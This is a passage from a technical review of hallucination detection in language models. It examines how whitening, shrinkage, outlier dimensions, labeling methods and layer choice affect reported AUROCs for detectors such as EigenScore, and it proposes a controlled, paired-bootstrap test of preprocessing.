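Adding αI after whitening is therefore equivalent to adding αΣ before whitening, which adds more in directions where the reference variance is high and less where it is low. For example, suppose one answer has variances 10 and 0.0001 and a second has 0.04 and 0.04. Without the regularizer, the second answer has the larger determinant, 0.0016 against 0.001. Adding α = 0.001 to the original variances reverses the order, giving 0.0017 for the second answer and 0.0110 for the first. If the reference variances are 10 and 0.0001, whitening before adding α restores the original order, giving 2.00 for the second answer and 1.00 for the first.

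### How many reference vectors whitening needs

A detector has to estimate Σ. A sample of N vectors gives a covariance matrix of rank at most N − 1, so whitening all 4,096 dimensions requires at least 4,097 vectors, and a reliable estimate takes many more. Random matrix theory gives the error for large samples of independent vectors. With γ = d/N, the variance of new data after whitening should be 1 in every direction but instead ranges from about

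1/(1 + √γ)² to 1/(1 − √γ)².

| Reference vectors, d = 4,096 | Lowest variance after whitening | Highest variance after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 (2 per dimension) | 0.34 | 11.7 |
| 40,960 (10 per dimension) | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| 409,600 (100 per dimension) | 0.83 | 1.2 |

The range does not depend on the true covariance matrix. With two vectors per dimension, some variances are underestimated by chance, and dividing by them during whitening creates new dominant directions. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so 40,960 tokens from a few documents give a less accurate covariance estimate than 40,960 independent vectors would.

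Whitening can also amplify noise in low-variance directions. It multiplies a direction with a variance of 0.0001 by 100. If that direction contains only rounding errors from a 16-bit model, those errors then get the same weight as any other direction.

Shrinkage limits both problems by mixing the estimate with a multiple of the identity:

Σ_s = (1 − s)Σ̂ + s v̄ I,

where Σ̂ is the sample covariance matrix, v̄ is its average variance and s lies between 0 and 1. With s = 0.1 and v̄ = 1, the direction with variance 0.0001 gets multiplied by 3.2 instead of 100. Outlier dimensions complicate the choice of s because they raise v̄. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, report an outlier dimension with a variance of about 3,512 in fine-tuned GPT-2. That one coordinate adds 4.6 to the average over all 768, almost as much as the entire variance of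 BERT's largest outlier dimension, 4.9. One could standardize the coordinates before shrinking, or discard the low-variance components altogether.

### A difference in means

Covariance estimation is also central to Lee, Seo and Lim's *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026). They ran factual and hallucinated texts from three datasets through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and took the hidden state of the last token. With labeled training data, they computed the difference between the two class means, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, and compared several classifiers. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

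| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto δ | 0.834 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no regularization | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, L2 regularization | 0.952 |
| Whitening, then L2 regularization | 0.790 |
| Logistic regression after removing δ | 0.499 |

Linear discriminant analysis uses the direction Σ_W⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ_W is the covariance matrix within each class. This gives less weight to directions with more noise. With shrinkage, the method closes 73% of the gap between projection onto δ and the best classifier. Lee and colleagues conclude that apparent complexity in the signal mostly reflects the difficulty of estimating a large covariance matrix. A small neural network did no better than regularized logistic regression, which supports this conclusion.

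The result for whitening fits this explanation. An invertible map doesn't change what an unregularized linear classifier can do, because the weights can compensate for it. But L2 regularization after whitening penalizes reliable and noisy directions equally. The covariance estimates were also poor, because the training sets were small relative to the 3,584 to 4,096 dimensions. TruthfulQA had 3,308 training examples (four fifths of 4,135), and FaithDial had about 4,700, barely more than one per dimension.

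The drop to chance after removing δ does not rule out other differences between the classes. Once the two classes have the same mean in the training data, the best weights for logistic regression are all zero, so a linear classifier fails whether or not such differences exist. Lee and colleagues also report that the 20 largest eigenvalues of the two classes correlate above 0.96, but two steeply falling lists of numbers usually correlate strongly, so the classes could still differ in covariance.

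Even so, covariance-based scores are poorly suited to detecting a mean shift. If all ten answers to a question move by the same vector, their sample-centred covariance matrix does not change. EigenScore reached only 0.565 in this experiment, although it was tested on fixed texts, which is far from its intended use with sampled answers.

A detector also cannot take δ from one dataset and use it on another. The directions from different datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.12, compared with 0.85 for two halves of TruthfulQA. In a pilot with Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the direction from the prepared texts gave an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model wrote itself.

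### Whitening in GPT-2

The most direct test of whitening for hallucinations used GPT-2 small, which has 768 coordinates. Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, wrote 30 prompts for each of three supposed types of hallucination:

- Weak context: openings such as "For example", which hardly constrain what follows.
- Wrong meaning: ambiguous openings such as "The bank announced record levels of".
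- Missing knowledge: invented or contradictory subjects, such as a proof that pi is rational.

The model continued each prompt for up to 60 tokens, and Korun recorded the last layer's hidden state for each new token. Before whitening, typical vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.993 with the nearest cluster centre, and the types differed only in the fourth decimal place.

Korun fitted the whitening on about 2,400 vectors from 40 other prompts. The whitening kept the top 256 principal components, which held 99.7% of the variance, and divided each by √(λᵢ + 0.00001), where λᵢ is its variance. Korun then grouped the whitened reference vectors into 40 clusters. The main measure was peak alignment, a vector's highest cosine similarity with any cluster centre. Korun ran the experiment 20 times, using different random seeds to generate the text.

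Average peak alignment was 0.180 for wrong meaning, 0.172 for weak context and 0.168 for missing knowledge, which is the order Korun had predicted. The next table compares the types in pairs. The corrected column gives the results of a stricter test that accounts for multiple comparisons. The AUROC column is calculated from the median effect size r as (1 + |r|)/2.

| Comparison | Significant runs | Significant after correction | AUROC | Runs with the same direction |
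|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning and missing knowledge | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.66 | 20 of 20 |
| Weak context and wrong meaning | 7 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.61 | 17 of 20 |
| Weak context and missing knowledge | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.58 | 18 of 20 |

Only the first comparison is reasonably stable, and its effect is moderate. The 20 runs also used the same prompts, so they don't test whether the result would hold for other prompts.

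With the first 15 prompts per type, Korun's strongest result came from the entropy of a vector's similarities to the cluster centres. This measure separated weak context from missing knowledge in 13 of 20 runs after correction, but in only one run when Korun doubled the number of prompts. The number of runs in which it separated wrong meaning from missing knowledge fell from six to zero. Korun traced the false result to the 16 highest-variance components and recommends testing any such finding on a larger set of prompts.

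A further analysis found the strongest differences in the 256 lowest-variance components, which hold less than 0.1% of the variance and which the main experiment had discarded. Peak alignment in these components separated wrong meaning from missing knowledge in 16 of 20 runs after correction. Whitening could reveal a signal here that ordinary scores miss, but estimates are also least reliable in these components. The analysis used only the original 15 prompts per type, the set that had produced the false result.

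Korun calls whitening a necessary step for geometric detection. The experiment does not establish this, because it does not compare whitened vectors with vectors that are only centred. Subtracting the mean might have been enough to bring the similarities down from 0.993. The experiment also compares types of prompts, not true and false answers, so it does not measure how much whitening would help detect hallucinations.

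### Do outlier dimensions carry information?

Standardization, component removal and whitening all reduce the weight of the dominant coordinates or directions, but these may contain the information a detector needs.

Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive, then tried to solve each task with a single threshold on the highest-variance coordinate. In GPT-2, the threshold was 91.7% accurate on film reviews, compared with 91.8% for the full model. Its average over the five tasks was 79.7%, compared with 81.9% for the full model. The average fell further in BERT, from 83.6% for the full model to 69.4%, and in RoBERTa, from 88.2% to 71.2%. Within a model, coordinates with higher variance tended to do better. But fine-tuning may have moved the relevant information into high-variance coordinates, and hallucination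 detectors are usually applied to models that have not been fine-tuned to identify false statements.

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied models without such training. They looked for last-layer coordinates that had extreme values on at least half of 50,000 texts, then set them to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly.

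| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| StableLM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions push predictions toward frequent tokens. Pythia 12B predicted 7,504 different tokens with all its dimensions, 11,116 without the outlier dimensions, and only 195, most often "the", with the outlier dimensions alone. Most of these coordinates are not outliers in earlier layers, so the result applies mainly to detectors that use the last layer.

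The outlier dimensions are therefore useful to the model, but their variance isn't necessarily useful to a detector. A spectral score measures how far hidden states spread, whatever the cause. If a coordinate varies with the next word's frequency, it adds spread that depends on wording rather than on whether the statement is true. Mu and Viswanath removed top components that also encoded word frequency, and this improved the comparison of meanings.

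Conversely, directions with little variance can carry useful information. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, δ accounted for less than 3% of the total variance, yet projecting onto it gave an AUROC of 0.834. Dominant directions were also informative. On TruthfulQA, a classifier that used only the five highest-variance directions reached 0.795, so removing them could discard some of the signal a detector needs.

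## How far reported performance depends on preprocessing

Hardly anyone has tested the corrections from the previous section on a spectral hallucination score while keeping everything else the same. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who implemented EigenScore in different ways. Another experiment corrects the scores instead of the hidden states.

### Independent versions of EigenScore

Chen and colleagues computed EigenScore from the last token at the middle layer, after finding that final layers and averaged tokens worked clearly worse. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used the same token and layer on newer models. *OpenHalDet* averages the answer tokens and uses the last layer by default. The table gives the AUROCs for the three datasets shared by all three studies.

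| Study | Model | Hidden state | CoQA | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Last token, middle layer | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.827 |
| *OpenHalDet* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Average token, last layer | 0.649 | 0.734 | 0.730 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Last token, middle layer | 0.525 | 0.530 | 0.588 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | Last token, middle layer | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.727 |

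On CoQA, *OpenHalDet* is more than 15 points below the original result. The choice of layer and token may contribute to this gap, but the two studies also differ in other ways:

- *OpenHalDet* samples five answers per question, not ten. Chen and colleagues found that AUROC rises with the number of samples up to about 15.
- It samples at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.5.
- GPT-4o mini labels the answers as correct or hallucinated, whereas Chen and colleagues measured their similarity to a reference answer.
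- Its version of SQuAD includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, which Chen and colleagues removed.
- The language models are newer and trained to follow instructions.

It is unclear which layer was used. The program takes the last layer whose hidden states it has stored, which may be a middle layer of the model because the default profiling configuration stores only some middle layers.

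Wang and colleagues' results show that the original choice of hidden state isn't always better. With the same Llama model on TriviaQA, they obtained an AUROC of 0.588 from the last token at the middle layer, 14 points below the *OpenHalDet* result. They attribute such poor results to text that the model writes after it has answered. When asked for the location of a radio station, Llama named the Ozark Mountains and then repeated itself until it reached the 30-token limit, so the last token came from the repetition. Mistral usually stops after one sentence, and its AUROC was much higher.

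Wang and colleagues then cut every answer after its first sentence. This raised the average AUROC of every detector they tested, with a larger gain for Llama than for Mistral. For EigenScore, cutting the answer only changes which token's hidden state is used, because later text cannot affect an earlier hidden state. Averaging over all answer tokens might dilute the effect of a bad ending, which could explain why *OpenHalDet* got better results with Llama, but nobody has tested this.

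*The Illusion of Progress* reports EigenScore AUROCs on TriviaQA of 0.734 for Llama and 0.652 for Mistral. Wang and colleagues tested the same two models, and their result was 15 points lower for Llama and 7 points higher for Mistral. A difference in method that shifts both models' scores equally, such as stricter labels, cannot explain both gaps.

Comparing EigenScore with another detector on the same answers removes some of these differences. In the original study, EigenScore beat word overlap between samples by about 6 points on CoQA and SQuAD. In *OpenHalDet*, EigenScore was worse than word overlap in 9 of 12 combinations of these three datasets and four models, and the differences ranged from −4.8 to +1.3 points. Both detectors used the same samples and labels, so *OpenHalDet*'s version of EigenScore seems to extract less from the hidden states. A poor choice of layer or token could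 explain this, but so could the number of samples or the temperature, if they affect the two detectors differently.

### How much the labels matter

*The Illusion of Progress* isolates the effect of the labels more cleanly, because it keeps the answers and scores the same and changes only how an answer counts as correct. One method requires enough word overlap with the reference answer, and the other uses GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table gives EigenScore's AUROC under both.

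| Dataset | Llama, word overlap | Llama, GPT-4o mini | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| SQuAD | 0.720 | 0.638 | 0.803 | 0.648 |
| TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.734 | 0.775 | 0.652 |

Changing only the method used to label the answers changes the AUROC by 2 to 20 points. In a check of 200 answers, labels from GPT-4o mini matched those of human annotators much more closely than labels based on word overlap did.

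Changing the cutoff within a single labeling method also has a large effect. Chen and colleagues measured 0.764 on CoQA when a correct answer needed a word-overlap score of 0.3, and 0.835 when it needed 0.7. This 7-point difference is several times the gain from clipping. A difference of a few points between studies is therefore weak evidence about preprocessing unless the studies label answers in the same way.

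### A protocol in which preprocessing cannot matter

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* reports much lower results. It tests EigenScore on three models with 4-bit weights, using ten samples per prompt and the last token at the final block. AUROC ranges from 0.433 to 0.529 across four datasets.

EigenScore does poorly here because it never uses the answers being labeled, not because of the choice of layer or token. Each dataset supplies a true and a false answer to the same prompt and labels each one, but EigenScore measures the spread of other answers that the model generates from the prompt alone.

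Suppose 200 prompts each appear once with a true answer and once with a false one. A score that depends only on the prompt gives both classes the same 200 values. A random false answer is then as likely to score above a random true answer as below it, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Sampling new answers for each entry adds noise to the score but no information about which answer is true, and no choice of layer, centring or whitening can add that information.

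The paper reaches the same conclusion about its protocol. Its classifiers, which do use the hidden states of the supplied answers, reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000, but the comparison does not measure how well EigenScore works on answers the model wrote itself.

### Comparing an answer with altered copies

Yeats and colleagues controlled the wording of the answers much more tightly. Each response follows a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They created errors of three sizes by adding larger and larger numbers to the correct answer.

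The Hidden Score's AUROC for the largest errors was 0.92 on multiplication but 0.57 when multiplication, history and counting were pooled, partly because typical scores differ so much between subjects.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. In one test, Yeats and colleagues treated responses as faulty if they gave the correct number but included a word such as "maybe" or "probably". On multiplication, the Hidden Score separated these responses from plain correct ones with an AUROC of 0.99, higher than its AUROC for the largest numerical errors.

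Their remedy, perturbation normalization, compares each response with six copies of itself. The copies differ only in the number, to which they add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5. If f is the original score and f₁, …, f₆ are the scores of the copies, the normalized score is

f* = (f − μ) / s,

where μ is the mean of the six scores and s is their standard deviation. A correct answer should score below its altered copies, which are all wrong. A wrong answer should not stand out in this way.

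If the correct answer scores 5.00 and its six wrong copies score 5.08, 5.08, 5.08, 5.12, 5.12 and 5.12, then μ = 5.10, s = 0.02 and f* = (5.00 − 5.10)/0.02 = −5. If the original answer is wrong and scores 5.10, one of its copies may contain the correct number. With copies that score 5.00, 5.08, 5.08, 5.10, 5.12 and 5.12, f* is about 0.4. All these scores might be 2 points higher in another subject, but f and μ would rise equally, so f* would not change. Dividing by s also cancels differences in scale.

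Each token's contribution to the Hidden Score depends only on that token and the ones before it, so tokens before the number have the same hidden states in all seven texts. If the texts also have the same number of tokens, the contributions of these earlier tokens cancel exactly in f − μ. The massive activations at the first token cancel too, so the method removes their effect on the score without clipping or centring.

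At layer 30, the normalized Hidden Score reached its pooled AUROC of 0.96 on the smallest errors. Matrix entropy did equally well, and normalization raised a related score based on attention weights from 0.55 to 0.89. Without normalization, the Hidden Score's AUROC on the same errors was 0.88 for multiplication, 0.66 for history and 0.51 for counting. The normalized pooled result is higher than all three, so normalization must also remove differences between questions within a subject.

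The method takes a moderate amount of computation. The model must process six more versions of each response, but it doesn't have to generate new answers and can reuse its computation for the text before the number. Finding the part of the response to check and choosing suitable alternatives is harder. Yeats and colleagues suggest using a second language model to find the answer within the response.

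Both tasks are unusually easy with numbers. Adding 1 to a correct product always gives a wrong answer of the same kind, but there is no equivalent change for a name or an explanation. If a model wrongly attributes *Hamlet* to Christopher Marlowe, copies that name Thomas Edison or Marie Curie would probably look much worse, so Marlowe could stand out as the best answer and pass as correct. A long response with several claims would need separate copies for each claim.

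When a numerical error is small, the copies may also include the correct answer. In an example from Yeats and colleagues, the response gives 4 × 3 as 11, and adding 1 produces the correct 12. The detector then compares the error directly with the correct answer, which is rarely possible for other kinds of question.

The errors also came from the researchers, who inserted wrong numbers that the model might never have written. A model usually assigns a fairly high probability to its own mistakes, so their scores may well be lower than those of the altered copies. The experiment shows that offsets between questions can hide a strong signal, but the figure of 0.96 may not carry over to real hallucinations. It also doesn't compare the method with picking the most probable of the seven numbers according to the model.

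### The smallest gain a test can detect

Many reported improvements are only one or two points, which may be less than the uncertainty of the measurement. For a true AUROC of A, measured on n₁ hallucinated and n₂ correct answers, a standard approximation for the standard error (SE) is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂),

with Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). Q₁ approximates the probability that two random hallucinated answers both score above the same correct one. Q₂ approximates the probability that one hallucinated answer scores above two random correct ones.

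For an AUROC of 0.8 measured on 250 answers in each class, the standard error is 0.020, or 2 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points in each direction. If researchers test two versions of a detector on separate sets of this size, the difference between the AUROCs has a standard error of 2.8 points.

Testing both versions on the same answers makes the difference more precise, because an unusually easy or hard set of questions affects both. If r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates, the standard error of their difference is approximately

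SE_diff = SE · √(2(1 − r)).

The table shows how many answers it takes for an observed one-point gain to be just significant at the 5% level when the AUROC is about 0.8.

| Correlation r | Answers needed per class |
|---|---|
| 0 (separate answers) | 7,500 |
| 0.5 | 3,800 |
| 0.9 | 750 |
| 0.95 | 380 |

Researchers would need a sample about twice as large to detect a true one-point gain in 80% of experiments. Detecting a gain half that size would require four times that larger sample.

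Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 1.1 to 1.2 points on CoQA and 0.6 to 0.8 on Natural Questions. If about half the answers were correct and the AUROCs with and without clipping were independent, the standard errors of these gains would be 0.7 and 1.1 points, and none of the gains would be significant. If the two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.8, the standard errors would fall to about 0.3 and 0.5 points, so the gains on CoQA would be clear but those on Natural Questions would still be doubtful. Chen and colleagues do not report the correlation, and clipping probably lowers it by changing the sampled answers.

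*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* reports an even smaller lead for effective rank over EigenScore, at most 0.6 points on average. Confirming a lead that small would take more than 20,000 answers per class without pairing, or more than 2,000 with pairing at a correlation of 0.9. D-Score's lead over the Hidden Score on FAVA is larger, at 4 to 10 points, but the test has only 167 passages per class. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so only the largest of the three leads would be significant.

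*OpenHalDet* estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new test sets at random from the original one, with replacement, and recomputing the AUROC each time. It does this for ten detectors with Llama 3.2 3B, though not for EigenScore. The results for word overlap show how much the size of the test set matters:

| Dataset | Test answers | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1,964 | 0.825 | 0.808–0.843 |
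| TruthfulQA | 154 | 0.618 | 0.532–0.704 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 33 | 0.726 | 0.539–0.887 |

*OpenHalDet* also uses the test set to decide whether high or low scores indicate hallucination, so no AUROC falls below 0.5. This inflates the results on small datasets. The printed AUROCs for HumanEval imply 10 answers in one class and 23 in the other. With so few answers, the AUROC of a random score would have a standard error of 0.11, and reversing the score whenever its AUROC fell below 0.5 would raise the average AUROC to about 0.59. The effect is negligible on TriviaQA.

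### Reporting the best layer

Choosing the best layer on the test data adds a similar bias. Suppose a score is no better than chance at every layer, and researchers test it on 167 answers per class. The AUROC at each layer then varies around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.032. If the layers were independent, the highest AUROC would average 0.527 among three layers, 0.549 among ten and 0.565 among 32.

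Hidden states in neighbouring layers are similar, so testing 32 layers gives fewer chances of a lucky result than 32 independent tests would. The bias from reporting the best layer is also small when performance hardly changes between layers, as with the Hidden Score on FAVA. It matters more for results close to chance, such as the best-layer AUROC of 0.53 that Yeats and colleagues report for large counting errors.

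Trained classifiers would lose little performance if researchers chose the layer on separate data. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) chooses it this way for detectors that combine information from many tokens. On short answers, moving two layers away from the chosen one typically lowered performance by 0.5 points, and by less than 1.3 points in nine cases out of ten. The final layer is a poorer choice. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026), a classifier for Qwen2.5 7B worked best at blocks 16–18 of 28 and less well towards the last block.

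Spectral scores seem to depend more on the layer. Wang and colleagues found a relatively large gap between EigenScore's AUROC at its usual middle layer and at its best layer. In the experiment by Yeats and colleagues, the Hidden Score worked best for the largest errors at layer 30 on multiplication, layer 16 on history and layer 14 on counting. A layer chosen on one subject may therefore be a poor choice for another.

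Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose the layer without labels. They estimate the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states from the distances between each vector and its two nearest neighbours. This dimension is roughly the number of independent ways the hidden states vary, and it usually peaks in the middle layers and often again near the output. Their method selects the layer at the first lasting peak.

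With trained classifiers on five question-answering datasets, the layer-selection method gave an average AUROC of 0.725 for Llama and 0.853 for Mistral, about the same as choosing the layer by its error on labelled validation data. Choosing the layer with the highest effective rank gave only 0.686 and 0.739. This could be partly because a large shared mean lowers the effective rank of an uncentred matrix but does not affect distances between vectors. Nobody has yet shown that the method also finds good layers for EigenScore.

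### A controlled test

An experiment could isolate the effect of preprocessing as follows:

1. Generate the answers once, label them once, and store the hidden states of all tokens at all layers.
2. Use a separate set of questions to choose the layer, the regularizer α and the direction of the score. Fit any clipping limits, means or whitening matrices on separate data too.
3. Compute the same score from the same stored vectors with each kind of preprocessing, including none.
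4. Draw questions from the test set at random, with replacement. Compute the AUROC of both versions on each draw and record the difference, then repeat this a few thousand times.

The middle 95% of the recorded differences is a 95% confidence interval for the gain. This paired bootstrap accounts for the correlation between the two versions. It should resample all answers to a question together and, in a dataset such as CoQA, all questions about the same passage, because they are not independent.

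The answers stay fixed in this test, so it does not measure any improvement that clipping produces by changing them. A separate comparison with newly generated answers could measure that improvement.

The table shows which of these conditions the published comparisons meet.

| Comparison | Same answers and labels | Layer chosen without test labels | Only preprocessing varied | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
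| Clipping, Chen and colleagues | No, clipping changes the answers | Partly | No | No |
| Feature-centring, Sriramanan and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Perturbation normalization, Yeats and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, applied to the scores | No |
| First sentence only, Wang and colleagues | Same answers, cut short | Yes for EigenScore | Yes, the choice of token | No |
| Detectors in *OpenHalDet* | Yes | Yes for EigenScore | No | No |

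Chen and colleagues only partly meet the second condition. They use the middle layer for every model, but they compared layers on CoQA, which is also one of their test datasets. None of the comparisons meets all four conditions. Korun's whitening experiment with GPT-2 small can't substitute for one that does, because it compares types of prompt instead of true and false answers.

Such a test would take little compute for anyone who already has the samples. In *OpenHalDet*, running EigenScore on up to 100 questions took 434 seconds, almost all of it spent generating the extra answers. Computing the score took under 8 milliseconds per question, so trying ten kinds of preprocessing would add only seconds. Two versions of a score computed from the same vectors should also be highly correlated, which makes small differences between them easier to detect. If the correlation were 0.95, a dataset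 the size of *OpenHalDet*'s TriviaQA test set would be large enough to detect a one-point gain, as long as neither true nor false answers are rare.
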